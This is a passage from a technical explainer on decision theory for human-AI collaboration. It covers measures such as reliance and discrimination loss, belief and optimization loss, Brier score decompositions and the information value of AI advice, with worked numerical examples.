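*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* measures reliance with two rates that depend on who turned out to be right. The first is how often people switch to the AI's answer when it is right and they were wrong. The second is how often they keep their own answer when they were right and the AI is wrong. The person in the example would score 72% on the first and 33% on the second, while the rational agent would score 71% and 81%. The agent does slightly worse on the first rate, although no one could make better decisions with the same signals. People can't be expected to reach 100% on both rates unless the signals reveal every mistake.

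Berger and colleagues turn similar rates into two quantities from signal detection theory, a method for studying how well people tell a signal from noise. *Response bias* is a person's general tendency to accept or reject advice. *Discrimination ability* is how well they tell right advice from wrong:

discrimination ability = z(share of right advice followed) − z(share of wrong advice followed)

Here z is the number of standard deviations above the mean that corresponds to a given share under a normal curve. For the disagreements in the example, the formula gives about 0.15 for the person and 1.44 for the rational agent. A low value can therefore mean that the person used the signals badly or that the signals were poor, and one has to know the benchmark to tell which. Berger and colleagues' model is consistent with the example on the best rate. In the model, being ready to accept advice improves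 the result when the AI is more accurate than the person, and a neutral attitude is best when the two are about equally accurate.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, also separate how much people follow the AI from how well they choose which answers to follow. They study settings where the person sees the AI's answer from the start, since many real decisions don't involve an independent first judgment. Without that judgment for comparison, they count adherence over all cases, including those where the person would have agreed with the AI anyway. For a yes-or-no task, they work out the lowest and highest accuracy possible at each level of adherence. If the AI is right 70% of the time and the person adheres to 70% of its answers, the final accuracy can range from 40% to 100%. A person who can't tell right answers from wrong ones would average 58%.

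They measure the quality of reliance by where the actual accuracy falls in this range, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. This is useful for comparing interventions. In one hypothetical case, a person starts with 50% adherence and 50% accuracy. One explanation lowers adherence to 30% and another raises it to 90%, and both raise accuracy to 60%. But the quality of reliance is 1 with the first explanation, because the person accepts only correct AI answers, and 0 with the second, because the person overrules only correct ones.

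The top of the range assumes that the person can recognise each of the AI's mistakes. In the example with 100 images, the person's final answers match the AI's in 88 cases, and the highest possible accuracy at that level is 90%. The constrained benchmark is only 81.6%, because no signal reveals the other mistakes. Even the rational agent would get a quality score of 0.65. Schoeffer and colleagues also treat adherence above the AI's accuracy as over-reliance, so by their standard the agent over-relies slightly, because it follows the AI 80% of the time and the AI is right 78% of the time. Their method is practical because it needs only the AI's accuracy, the adherence level and the final accuracy, but its quality score can't separate a poor choice of cases from a lack of information.

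Fok and Weld's strategy-graded reliance is closest to the approach of Guo and colleagues, who present their work as a way to define and calculate strategy-graded reliance precisely. Both approaches judge reliance by what the person could have expected, but Fok and Weld judge each decision separately, so they split the same loss differently. In the example, following the AI on 13 blurred images is over-reliance and loses 3.9 points. Overruling it on 5 clear images is under-reliance and loses 3.5 points, which again gives a total of 7.4.

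The two splits differ in how they treat errors in opposite directions. The person wrongly overruled the AI on 5 clear images and wrongly followed it on 13 blurred ones. Guo and colleagues' method pairs the 5 clear images with 5 of the blurred ones and counts these pairs as discrimination loss, so only the remaining 8 blurred images count towards the reliance loss. Someone designing a training course may find the case-by-case split easier to use, since it shows which images people get wrong and in which direction. It also avoids the impression that the person's only problem is trusting the AI too much.

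Both versions depend on what information the person could have used. If the person couldn't see whether an image was blurred, all 12 times they overruled the AI would count as under-reliance, because the AI is right in most disagreements overall.

### When the final answer is neither recommendation

The reliance level works best when the final decision has to match either the AI's answer or the person's own. With four possible answers, someone might see the AI's suggestion, reconsider and choose a third option. The definition counts this as not following the AI, the same as ignoring it, even though the advice changed the person's mind.

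For numerical answers, researchers often measure the *weight of advice*, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI (2025)* describes as the degree to which people shift their answer towards the AI's. If someone first estimates 40, sees the AI's estimate of 60 and settles on 50, they have moved halfway, so the weight is 0.5. The ranking procedure doesn't directly apply to numerical answers, because people choose how far to move in each case, not just whether to follow the AI. Guo and colleagues leave an extension to continuous answers for future work.

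The weight of advice would not fill the gap by itself. Moving halfway toward the AI's estimate may be sensible when the two estimates are about equally reliable, but a mistake when one is much better. The measure is also undefined when the person and the AI give the same number, because there is no distance to move. Yet agreement can be a good reason to revise an estimate, as with the two forecasts of 0.7 that together justified a forecast of about 0.845.

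## Information that never reaches the decision

A reliance level makes sense only when a person chooses between two answers. In their 2023 work on charts, Wu and colleagues split the loss differently, using a method that works for any kind of action, including reporting a probability. Their method depends on how much one could learn about the outcome from the person's decisions alone.

### The calibrated score

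Imagine a rational agent who sees none of the signals. In each case it sees only the decision the person made, and it knows how often each outcome follows each decision. It may then take any action it likes. The *calibrated score* is the agent's expected payoff:

calibrated score = Σ P(d) × max over a of E[S(a, outcome) | d]

Here d is the person's decision and a is the agent's action. The agent can't distinguish between cases in which the person made the same decision, so it can only assign one action to each decision. Whenever the person chooses d, the agent takes the action a that works best on average across those cases.

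The calibrated score is never below the person's own score, because the agent could leave every decision as it is. It is also never below the score of the best fixed action, because the agent could ignore the decisions. If the person had only the listed signals, the calibrated score can't exceed the rational benchmark, because the decisions then contain no more information about the outcome than the signals do. A calibrated score above the benchmark would suggest that the person knew something the researcher had left off the list.

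The gap between the benchmark and the person's score therefore has two parts:

belief loss = rational benchmark − calibrated score

optimization loss = calibrated score − person's score

*Belief loss* is the value of the information missing from the decisions. *Optimization loss* occurs when a person's decisions reflect the information but the person chose the wrong action in response to it. Relabelling the decisions would remove this loss without anyone reviewing the cases again. Wu and colleagues express both losses as percentages of the value of information, which is the benchmark minus the score of the best fixed action.

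The method carries over easily from charts to AI advice. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* treats people's decisions as one more signal available to a rational agent. In their 2025 paper, Guo and colleagues explain the intuition that any information people use should eventually show up as variation in their decisions.

### A forecaster who seems to know nothing

Suppose an event happens half the time. A signal is high or low equally often, and the event follows 80% of the high signals and 20% of the low ones. A rational agent who sees the signal would report a probability of 0.8 when it is high and 0.2 when it is low.

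A person misreads the signal in one case out of six. They report 0.9 when they think it is high and 0.1 when they think it is low. The event then occurs in 5/6 × 0.8 + 1/6 × 0.2 = 70% of the cases where they report 0.9, and in 30% of those where they report 0.1. With squared error as the scoring rule, lower numbers are better:

| Forecaster | Reports | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who ignores the signal | always 0.5 | 0.25 |
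| The person | 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.25 |
| An agent who sees only the person's reports | 0.7 or 0.3 | 0.21 |
| An agent who sees the signal | 0.8 or 0.2 | 0.16 |

The person's error is 0.25, the same as if they had ignored the signal and always reported 0.5. Yet their reports separate likely events from unlikely ones fairly well, and an agent who saw only those reports could reduce the error to 0.21. The person's error exceeds the benchmark's by 0.09, of which 0.05 (56%) is belief loss and 0.04 (44%) is optimization loss. For someone who always reported 0.5, the entire 0.09 would be belief loss.

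Someone can even score poorly after reading every signal correctly. If they mixed up the two ends of the scale, reporting 0.2 for high signals and 0.8 for low ones, their error would be 0.52. Their calibrated score would still match the benchmark, so their belief loss would be zero.

The two shares don't predict what training would achieve. If the person learned to read every signal correctly but went on reporting 0.9 and 0.1, their error would fall by 0.08, to 0.17. That improvement is larger than the belief loss of 0.05 because 0.9 is less of an exaggeration when the true rate is 80% than when it is 70%. If they instead kept misreading one case in six but reported 0.8 and 0.2, an optimization loss of 0.01 would remain, because those forecasts are right only for someone who reads every signal correctly.

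The shares also depend on the scoring rule. The logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, and it penalises confident mistakes more heavily. With this score, 42% of the same person's loss is belief loss and 58% is optimization loss, and the person does worse than someone who always reports 0.5. A researcher who says that people "mostly" failed to extract the information, or "mostly" failed to use it, should therefore say which payoff they mean.

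### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

Meteorologists have separated similar quantities for decades. They call the average squared error of probability forecasts the *Brier score*, and Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, divided it into three terms:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

To calculate them, one groups the cases by forecast and finds how often the event occurred in each group:

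- *Reliability* is the average squared distance between the forecast and the event's frequency in that group. Despite the name, a larger value means worse forecasts.
- *Resolution* is the average squared distance between each group's frequency and the overall frequency. It is larger when the forecasts sort the cases better.
- *Uncertainty* is the overall frequency times one minus that frequency.

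In the example, reliability is (0.7 − 0.9)² = 0.04, resolution is (0.7 − 0.5)² = 0.04 and uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The person's reports are as exaggerated as they are informative, so reliability and resolution cancel, leaving 0.25.

Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives a short derivation that makes the link to the calibrated score clear. Each term in the decomposition is an average score or a difference between two average scores. Reliability is the error of the forecasts minus their error after recalibration, which is the optimization loss. Resolution is the error of a constant forecast minus the error after recalibration, which is what the reports are worth to an agent who knows only the overall frequency. Uncertainty is the error of the constant forecast.

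Siegert also warns that the overall frequency is often too easy a reference to beat. For forecasts of European summer temperatures, resolution was 0.079 °C (on a scoring rule for continuous quantities) when the reference was the long-run record, but only 0.043 °C when it was a forecast based on the previous year's temperature. Experiments on AI advice have the same problem if participants could predict the outcomes partly from the order of the cases, because the best fixed action would then understate how well people could do without the signals.

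Belief loss has no counterpart among Murphy's terms, which one can calculate from a list of forecasts and outcomes. Calculating belief loss also requires knowing how good the forecasts could have been. In the example, the signal allows a resolution of (0.8 − 0.5)² = 0.09 and the person's reports achieve 0.04, so the belief loss is 0.05.

These results also hold for scoring rules other than squared error. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, derived the three terms for every strictly proper scoring rule, meaning one under which only the honest report maximises the expected payoff. Bröcker also treats one forecaster as better informed than another if the first is *sufficient* for the second, meaning that the first could imitate the second by adding randomness to their own forecasts. An agent who sees the signal could imitate the person in the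 example by swapping high and low in a random sixth of cases and then reporting 0.9 or 0.1. These reports would have the same statistical relation to the event as the person's own. Bröcker proved that a sufficient forecaster always has at least as much resolution as the other, so the belief loss can't be negative under these scoring rules.

*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) proves that relabelling a forecaster's reports, by any rule, can reduce only the reliability term of the expected error. The rest of the error depends on how the reports sort the cases, which new labels don't change.

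### Why yes-or-no decisions hide calibration errors

In the example with 100 images, the person's final answers were right 76.6% of the time, whether they answered "present" or "absent". An agent who saw only those answers would have no reason to change any of them. The calibrated score is therefore also 76.6, the optimization loss is zero, and the entire 7.4-point gap to the benchmark counts as belief loss.

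According to Wu and colleagues, this happens for every yes-or-no decision that scores above the best fixed action. The agent can only keep such decisions, reverse them, always say yes or always say no. In every case, keeping and reversing give one yes and one no between them, as do the two fixed answers, so both pairs have the same average score. If keeping the decisions beats both fixed answers, reversing them must be worse than both, so the agent will keep them.

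An optimization loss of zero is therefore weak evidence of how well people used what they saw. In the car-park example, the chance of frost on the four kinds of night is 0.6%, 4.8%, 10.6% and 15.9%, and salting is worthwhile only above 10%. Suppose an anxious caretaker uses the charts to rank the nights correctly by risk, but takes the four chances to be 1%, 15%, 25% and 35%. They salt on all but the safest nights and score −6.87 on average, against the benchmark of −5.69.

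If the researcher recorded only whether the caretaker salted, relabelling wouldn't help. Frost follows on 10.4% of the nights when they salt, which is just enough to justify salting, so the whole loss of about 1.2 points would count as belief loss. If the researcher asked for the chance of frost instead, an agent could use the four different answers to tell the four kinds of night apart and reach −5.69. The whole loss would then count as optimization loss, even though the caretaker's beliefs and behaviour are the same in both cases.

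For this reason, Wu and colleagues recommend offering participants more than two actions or asking for their beliefs directly. Hullman and colleagues give similar advice and suggest a proper scoring rule for the reported probabilities.

In an experiment by Kale, Kay and Hullman (2021), participants saw charts of a fantasy sports team's predicted scores with and without a new player. They decided whether to pay for the player and estimated the chance that the team would score higher with the player. Wu and colleagues reanalysed the results and found that the decisions scored fairly close to the benchmark. The estimates did much worse when converted into decisions by the optimal rule, but relabelling them improved their score considerably. Wu and colleagues conclude that participants had taken in much of what the charts showed but struggled to express it as a probability.

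That reading seems right, though the comparison isn't quite fair to the estimates. Participants earned nothing for accurate estimates, and their decision depended on the chance of winning, which is a different number from the one they estimated. The decisions scored above the best fixed action, so their optimization loss was zero because of how it is calculated. Their small total loss is better evidence that people decided well.

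Wu and colleagues found a clearer case of optimization loss in an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues (2018), where participants saw predictions of a bus's arrival and chose when to go to the stop. They could pick any time from 0 to 30 minutes, which left much more room for relabelling. In all but one combination of display and payoff scheme, the chosen times carried more than 60% of the value of the available information. The exception, at 47%, was a display that gave a single arrival time with no indication of uncertainty. But participants often used this information poorly when choosing a time, and optimization loss was a large part of their total loss. Ranking the displays by payoff alone would not separate how well people read them from how well they chose when to go to the stop.

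### What belief loss and optimization loss can include

The calculation separates perceiving from acting less sharply than the names suggest. Hullman and colleagues list four steps at which a decision-maker can lose payoff. A person may start with wrong beliefs about how common the outcome is (prior loss), misread the signal (receiver loss), revise their beliefs too much or too little (updating loss), or choose the wrong action given what they believe (optimization loss). They say the calibrated score separates receiver loss from optimization loss.

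Belief loss and optimization loss are harder to separate in real data. The forecaster who misreads one signal in six produces the same reports as someone who reads every signal correctly but hits the wrong key one time in six. Hullman and colleagues count wrong key presses as optimization loss, but the calibrated score counts them as belief loss because no relabelling can separate the slips from the other reports. Wu and colleagues also include wrong starting beliefs in optimization loss. They point out that many experiments never tell participants how common the outcome is, so some of this loss may reflect poor instructions.

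The result also depends on whose decisions the agent sees together. Suppose two people read every signal correctly, but one of them reverses the scale, reporting 0.2 instead of 0.8 and 0.8 instead of 0.2. Analyzed separately, neither has any belief loss. If a researcher pools their reports without recording who made them, the event follows half of the 0.8s and half of the 0.2s, so the reports seem to contain no information about it.

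### Comparing the two splits

The 2024 framework of Guo and colleagues, which separates reliance loss from discrimination loss, also places a constrained rational agent between the person and the benchmark. That agent sees all the information but has to follow the AI as often as the person did, whereas the agent behind the calibrated score can choose any action but sees only the person's decisions.

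| | Reliance and discrimination loss | Belief and optimization loss |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Did the person follow the AI at the wrong rate, or in the wrong cases? | Did the decisions lack the information, or did the person act on it badly? |
| Suitable decisions | A choice between the AI's answer and one's own | Any action, most usefully a probability or a number |
| Needs a first judgment | Yes | Only if it is one of the signals |
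| Baseline | The better of the AI and the person alone | The best fixed action |
| Loss in the 100-image example | 2.4 + 5.0 points | 7.4 + 0 points |

The percentages aren't comparable either. The 7.4 points are 123% of the 6-point value of combination, but only 22% of the 34 points that the signals add to the best fixed answer.

The losses in the two splits don't correspond one to one. Someone who followed the AI on every image would score 78 and lose 6 points, all of which would be reliance loss in one split and belief loss in the other. Over-reliance can keep information from reaching the decision, because a person who always copies the AI uses none of what they could see for themselves, such as whether an image was blurred.

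For yes-or-no tasks with AI advice, the 2024 split is usually more informative. It distinguishes the three people who scored 76.6 while following the AI in 45%, 70% and 95% of disagreements, whereas the calibrated score is the same for all three. Only the calibrated score applies to probability reports. An experiment could use both measures by asking for a yes-or-no decision and a probability in each case.

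### Other meanings of "information loss"

Belief loss is easy to confuse with information loss, which is the gap between the rational benchmark's performance and that of someone who knows the outcome. In the forecasting example, someone who knew the outcome would have an error of zero, so the person's error of 0.25 consists of 0.16 of information loss, 0.05 of belief loss and 0.04 of optimization loss.

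The bus experiment also shows information loss in the narrower sense used by Wu and colleagues, who compare each display with the best alternative display. One text display gave a time together with a 99% probability. Different predictions could produce the same text, so even a rational agent who read it would lose 5% to 7% of the value of information, depending on the payoff scheme. A designer can recover that loss by choosing another display. The term also appears in the subtitle of *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, next to reliability and uncertainty, so the meaning of a figure for "information loss" depends on which two scores the author subtracted.

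## What each signal is worth

Belief loss measures how much information is missing from a person's decisions, but it doesn't show which signal that information comes from. A designer who wants to recover the 7.4 points in the 100-image example needs to know whether to draw attention to the AI's answer, the person's own first judgment or the quality of the image. Guo and colleagues (2025) value each signal by how much better a rational agent could do with it.

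### Information value

Let R(V) be the expected payoff of a rational agent who sees the signal V, which may also be a set of several signals, and let R(∅) be the payoff of the best fixed action. The *information value* of V is the difference:

information value of V = R(V) − R(∅)

In the 100-image example, R(∅) is 50.

| What the agent sees | Score | Information value |
|---|---|---|
| Image quality | 50 | 0 |
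| Person's first judgment | 70 | 20 |
| AI's answer | 78 | 28 |
| First judgment and image quality | 70 | 20 |
| AI's answer and image quality | 78 | 28 |
| AI's answer and first judgment | 78 | 28 |
| All three | 84 | 34 |

Amin and colleagues point out that information value equals the average reduction in the outcome's variance when the scoring rule is squared error, and the mutual information between the signal and the outcome when it is the logarithmic score.

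### What a signal adds to existing decisions

Someone choosing an AI for a hospital already has doctors who make diagnoses, so the useful quantity is what the AI would add to those diagnoses. If D stands for the decisions that a person, an AI or a team already makes, the *complementary information value* of V is:

complementary information value of V = R(D and V) − R(D)

R(D) is the calibrated score, so the complementary information value equals the belief loss if V contains every available signal and the person knew nothing else. With human decisions as D and AI predictions as V, the formula measures what the AI could contribute to the human decisions. Swapping them gives what people could contribute to the AI.

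Like the calibrated score, the measure assumes that information people use shows up as variation in their decisions. Suppose a radiologist considers heart size. Over many scans, the diagnoses for large hearts should then differ from those for small ones. An agent who sees the diagnoses can learn some of what heart size reveals about the disease, so the agent will gain less from also being told the size.

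Guo and colleagues give two possible reasons for a small complementary value. The signal may have little to do with the outcome, or the decisions may already reflect it. The signal's plain information value helps to tell these apart, because if a signal is valuable alone but adds nothing to the decisions, they must already reflect its information.

This overlap doesn't prove that the person looked at the signal. The radiologist may have ignored the heart and judged by fluid in the lungs, which often accompanies an enlarged heart. The overlap also doesn't prove that the person acted well. The forecaster who mixed up the two ends of the scale had a terrible score, yet the signal would add nothing to that forecaster's reports.

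A large value can also mislead if the researcher records the decisions too coarsely. In the car-park example, the chart has a complementary value of about 1.2 points over the anxious caretaker's yes-or-no decisions, but none over the probabilities the caretaker reports.

### The value in a single case

Complementary information value is an average over all cases, and a signal may be useful in only a few of them. Guo and colleagues therefore also define an instance-level version, for the cases in which the signal takes a particular value v:

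instance-level value = payoff in those cases from acting on D and v − payoff in those cases from acting on D alone

Here D is the AI's answers, and V is the person's judgment together with the image quality. On the 50 clear images, the agent follows the AI with or without V, so V's instance-level value is zero. On the 50 blurred images, V leads the agent to switch to the person's answer in the 20 disagreements and get 13 right instead of 7, an average gain of 0.12 points per blurred image. Averaged over all 100 images, the complementary information value is 0.06 points per image, or 6 points in total.

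The definition also allows a *counterfactual* signal, in which the agent acts on a value v′ that differs from the true value v, while the payoff still depends on the actual cases. If the agent believed that the clear images were blurred, it would side with the person in the 20 clear disagreements and get 3 right instead of 17, a loss of 0.28 points per clear image. If it believed that the blurred images were clear, it would follow the AI throughout and gain nothing. A false signal can't have a higher expected payoff than the true one, because the agent's response to the true value is already the best for those cases. Guo and colleagues use such counterfactuals to build explanations of AI predictions.

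### Why the values don't add up

In the example, image quality alone adds nothing to the AI's answers, even though the AI didn't use it and it can be worth something. Its small value therefore doesn't mean that the AI already used it or that it is worthless. The person's judgment alone also adds nothing, but together the two add 6 points, which is the whole value of combination.

The extreme case is an outcome that depends on whether two fair coins match. Seeing one coin has no value because the chance of a match stays at 50%, but seeing both reveals whether they match. Guo and colleagues give a version of this example, known in computing as XOR (exclusive or), and warn that testing signals one at a time can miss such combinations.

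To divide the credit, they use the *Shapley value* from cooperative game theory, which is the amount a signal adds when it arrives, averaged over every order in which the signals could arrive. If the person's judgment reaches the agent before the image quality, the judgment adds 0 points and the quality adds 6. In the opposite order the amounts swap, so each signal gets 3 points.

The credit each signal gets depends on what information the agent starts with. If the agent starts without the AI's answer and the full 34 points are divided among all three signals, the AI's answer gets 20, the person's judgment 12 and the image quality 2. These shares divide the total fairly, but they don't show how much a single change would help. For example, an agent who already had the AI's answer would gain nothing from learning only the image quality, even though image quality gets 2 points here.

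With many signals, there are too many combinations to check. Guo and colleagues offer a shortcut that adds, at each step, the signal with the largest complementary value. The shortcut ranks signals in the same order as the Shapley value if each signal's contribution shrinks as others are added. The 100-image example violates that condition. Once the agent has the AI's answer, the other two signals tie with a complementary value of zero, and whichever one the shortcut adds last gets credit for all 6 points.

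### Complements and substitutes

Economists call two goods substitutes if having one makes the other less valuable, and complements if it makes the other more valuable. *Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) applies the same idea to signals. For a commuter deciding whether to take an umbrella, a barometer reading and a cloudy sky are substitutes, since each is probably worth less once the commuter has seen the other. Temperature and dew point are complements, because rain is related only loosely to each of them but closely to the gap between them.

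In the 100-image example, the two answers are substitutes, because they are worth 28 and 20 points separately but only 28 together. Whether they are substitutes depends on the payoff as well as on the signals. Suppose the decision is whether to treat, with 1 point for treating someone who has the condition and a loss of 6 points for treating someone who doesn't. Treatment then makes sense only if the probability of the condition is above about 86%. If we know only that the AI answered "present", the probability is 78%, and if we know only that the person did, it is 70%, so neither answer is worth anything by itself. When both answer "present", which happens in 30 cases, the probability is 90%, and treating these people earns 27 − 18 = 9 points, so with this payoff the two answers are complements.

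Chen and Waggoner found that only trivial signals are substitutes in every decision problem. They also show that when someone can use only a few signals, and the signals are substitutes, efficient methods are guaranteed to find a selection worth at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best one. For complements, no method can guarantee any fixed share of the best value without trying an enormous number of combinations. Someone who picked signals one at a time in the 100-image example would take the AI's answer, see that neither remaining signal improved the score, and stop 6 points short.

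### The most accurate AI may not be the best adviser

Amin and colleagues apply this reasoning to the choice of an AI. They write v(A) for the information value of the AI's signal and v(H) for that of everything the person knows. The *marginal value* of the AI is what it adds to the person's knowledge:

v(A | H) = v(A, H) − v(H)

This is complementary information value, but with the person's knowledge in place of their decisions. The marginal value exceeds v(A) exactly when the AI and the person together are worth more than the sum of their separate values. In the rare-disease example, with one point per correct decision, a flag from the doctor or the AI alone is worth nothing, but the two flags together are worth about 39 points per 100,000 people.

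Amin and colleagues prove that the ratio of v(A | H) to v(A) can take any value from zero upwards. They use the logarithmic score, but the construction also works with accuracy. For an example of a high ratio, suppose an AI answers fifty-fifty questions correctly 90% of the time, but a random 40% of its answers are then reversed. The resulting answers are right 58% of the time, so the AI alone is worth 8 points per 100 cases. A person who knows only which answers are reversed can restore the 90%, so for that person the AI is worth 40 points. As the share of reversed answers approaches half, v(A) approaches zero while v(A | H) stays at 40, so the ratio grows without limit.

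The ratio is low, for example, if the person already has the AI's information in 80% of cases and no information in the rest. The AI can then help only in the remaining 20%, so its marginal value is a fifth of the value it would have on its own.

An AI with a higher benchmark score can therefore be worth less as an adviser. Suppose a newer AI gets 80 of the 100 images right instead of 78. It is right on all 70 images that the person gets right alone, and on 10 of the 30 that the person gets wrong. A rational agent who combines its answers with the person's judgment and the image quality would score 80, the same as the newer AI alone. With the original AI, the agent would score 84. For a person who can already see whether an image is blurred, the newer AI is worth 10 points and the original 14.

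The ranking also depends on the person. If someone made the same first judgments but couldn't tell clear images from blurred ones, the original AI would be worth only 8 points to them and the newer one still 10. Amin and colleagues warn that an AI's benchmark results may improve because it has become better at things the person already knows. v(A) and v(A | H) assume ideal use, and a person who combines the signals badly can lose some or all of the marginal value.

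### When the payoff is uncertain

All these values depend on a scoring rule, and often nobody can say exactly which rule is right. Guo and colleagues mention doctors who consider a missed diagnosis more or less serious depending on the patient's age.

*U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) shows how much the choice of loss can matter. An event happens half the time, and a forecaster always reports 0% or 100% and is right in 80% of cases. The forecasts have an average squared error of 0.20, better than the 0.25 from always reporting 50%. A gambler has to bet on each event. A bet that it happens wins 0.9 if right and loses 0.1 if wrong, while a bet that it doesn't wins 0.1 if right and loses 0.9 if wrong. Following the forecasts earns 0.3 per bet on average, but always betting that the event happens earns 0.4. This is because the event still happens after 20% of the "0%"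 forecasts, and at these odds betting on it is the better choice whenever its probability is above 10%. A rational agent would ignore the forecasts, so their information value is zero for this gambler, although it is 0.09 under squared error.

Blackwell's ordering compares signals without choosing a payoff. One signal is *Blackwell more informative* than another if it is worth at least as much in every decision problem. This holds exactly when one could imitate the second signal by adding random noise to the first (*garbling* it), as with Bröcker's sufficient forecasters. The two AIs in the last example can be ranked this way, because reversing a random 1 in 30 of the newer AI's answers would lower its accuracy from 80% to 78%. Anyone who has no other information should therefore prefer the newer AI, whatever the stakes.

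For a yes-or-no outcome, we can cover every decision problem by testing a simple family of scoring rules, each with a single threshold. Guo and colleagues illustrate this form with an umbrella decision. Going without an umbrella in the rain loses 100 points and carrying one on a dry day loses 50, so taking the umbrella is the better choice when the chance of rain is above one third. Plotted against the chance of rain, the best expected payoff forms two straight lines that meet at one third, where the better action changes. *V-shaped scoring rules* have this form, and *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (2020) defines them by the position of the kink and the slopes on either side.

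In the version used by Guo and colleagues, the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For a kink μ of up to one half, the payoff is:

- for a report above μ: 1/2 + (outcome − μ) / (2(1 − μ))
- for a report of μ or below: 1/2 − (outcome − μ) / (2(1 − μ))

The rule is mirrored for higher kinks. When μ is one third, it matches the umbrella decision except for scale and amounts that depend only on the weather.

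The argument that these rules suffice has four steps:

1. Any decision problem can be rewritten as a proper scoring rule. A person reports a probability, receives the action that would be best if the report were true, and earns that action's payoff. As Kleinberg and colleagues show, honest reporting is then optimal.
2. The expected payoff of each action is a straight line when plotted against the probability of the outcome. The best attainable payoff follows whichever line is highest, so it bends upwards wherever the best action changes.
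3. Any such bent line is the sum of one straight line and a set of Vs, with a kink at each bend and a positive weight on each V.
4. The straight line adds nothing to the value of a signal, because a rational agent's probabilities after seeing the signal average out to the probability before it. The information value in the original problem is therefore a weighted sum of the values at the separate thresholds.

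If one signal is at least as valuable as another at every threshold, it is at least as valuable in any weighted sum, and so in every decision problem. The same argument applies to scoring rules that curve smoothly, such as squared error, which have infinitely many small bends. Squared error weights every threshold equally if the Vs are equally steep.

Researchers can compare what two signals would add to a person's decisions by making the same check with complementary information values. In practice, they test a grid of thresholds. Guo and colleagues used steps of 0.01 to compare AI models that read chest X-rays. *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (2026) uses a grid of kinks in the same way to design forecasts for users whose payoffs are unknown.

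### Signals that can't be ranked

Many pairs of signals have no Blackwell ranking. Suppose 50 of 100 patients have a condition, and a clinic can afford one of two tests. A balanced test is right for 40 of the 50 sick patients and 40 of the 50 healthy ones. A rule-out test is positive for all 50 sick patients but also for 25 of the healthy ones. The table counts costs in units of the cheaper mistake:

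| Cost of missing a sick patient | Cost of treating a healthy one | Treat above | Value of balanced test | Value of rule-out test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 10% | 0 | 25 |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 30 | 25 |
| 1 | 3 | 75% | 10 | 0 |

When missing a sick patient is nine times as bad as treating a healthy one, even a negative result on the balanced test leaves a 20% chance of disease, which is high enough to treat. The clinic would treat everyone whatever the result, so the test is useless to it. When unnecessary treatment is three times as bad as missing a sick patient, a positive result on the rule-out test means only a 67% chance of disease, which is too low to treat, so the clinic would treat nobody.

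Neither test is better at every threshold, but the rule-out test is better whenever missing a patient is more than 1.5 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, which corresponds to any threshold below 40%. If everyone involved agrees that the ratio is above 1.5, they don't have to settle its exact value. If their thresholds lie on both sides of 40%, they can't choose between the tests from the data alone, and someone has to judge how bad each mistake is. The balanced test does better on squared error, by 0.090 to 0.083, but only because of how squared error weights the thresholds.

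A Blackwell ranking can also fail once the person has other information. The newer AI in the earlier example is Blackwell more informative than the original, yet the original is worth more to a person who can see the quality of the image. *Comparisons of Signals* (Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica, 2024) identifies when one signal is more valuable than another regardless of the payoff and the other signals available. Each time the better signal arrives, it must either reveal the outcome or let the person infer what the other signal would have been. The newer AI's answer does neither. Few real pairs of AI models are likely to meet this condition, so a hospital choosing between two of them will usually have to measure what each adds to its own doctors' judgments.

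The order of signals can matter as well. *Strong Dominance for Dynamic Signals* (Whitmeyer and Williams, 2024) describes a person who sees one test result and can then either act or pay a small fee to see the other. One test is right 75% of the time and the other 67%. She is better off seeing the weaker test first, because her final choices are the same in either order but she pays the fee in 60% of cases instead of 65%.

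With more than two possible outcomes, checking thresholds is no longer enough. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that for four or more outcomes, no family of scoring rules described by a finite number of parameters can do what the V-shaped rules do for two. They also show that checking each outcome separately isn't enough, by constructing forecasts of three outcomes that are perfectly calibrated for each outcome alone but lead some users to do worse than if they had known only the overall frequencies. Kailin Chen (2025) proposes less demanding rankings, including one that compares signals only in decisions between two actions. These rankings cover more pairs of signals than Blackwell's and are easier to check, but a higher rank guarantees less. A model that ranks higher for every choice between treating and not treating might still be worse for a doctor choosing among three treatments.

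## Getting the numbers from an experiment

The example with 100 images gave exact probabilities, so calculating its benchmarks took only arithmetic. In an experiment, researchers have only a table of cases and decisions and must estimate the probabilities from it.

### The data to collect

Reliance loss and discrimination loss require the following records:

| Record | Purpose |
|---|---|
| The outcome of each case | Scoring every answer |
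| The AI's recommendation and the person's judgment before seeing it | The baseline, and which cases are disagreements |
| Whatever else the person could see about the case | The benchmark |
| The final decision, and who made it | Each person's score and quota |
| The payoff for each action and outcome | All of the above |

In their imagined re-arrest experiment, Guo and colleagues have each of the 200 participants judge 20 cases alone and then again with the AI's advice, which gives 4,000 rows of data. They add that participants need to form their own view and look at the advice. Someone who ignores the AI, or copies it without thinking, isn't choosing between two answers, so their reliance level would be misleading.

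The features of the case matter most when the answers are yes or no, because two such answers have only four combinations. In the 100-image example, an agent who saw only the answers scored 78, the same as the baseline. A researcher who saved the answers but not the images would wrongly conclude that the task left no room for complementary performance.

The 4,000 rows may also contain less information than they appear to. If all 200 participants saw the same 20 defendants, the data would include only 20 outcomes. Recruiting more participants would make their average score more precise but would add almost nothing to what the researcher knows about re-arrest.

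Short sessions cause a different problem. Suppose each participant sees 20 images, including four clear and four blurred disagreements, and tosses a coin to decide whether to follow the AI in each disagreement. Their long-run reliance level is 50%, the appropriate level, so their true reliance loss is zero. But in eight tosses, most participants will follow the AI more or fewer than four times. If each participant has a separate quota, this chance variation adds an average of 2.7 points per 100 cases to the measured reliance loss and reduces the measured discrimination loss by the same amount.

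### When every case is unique

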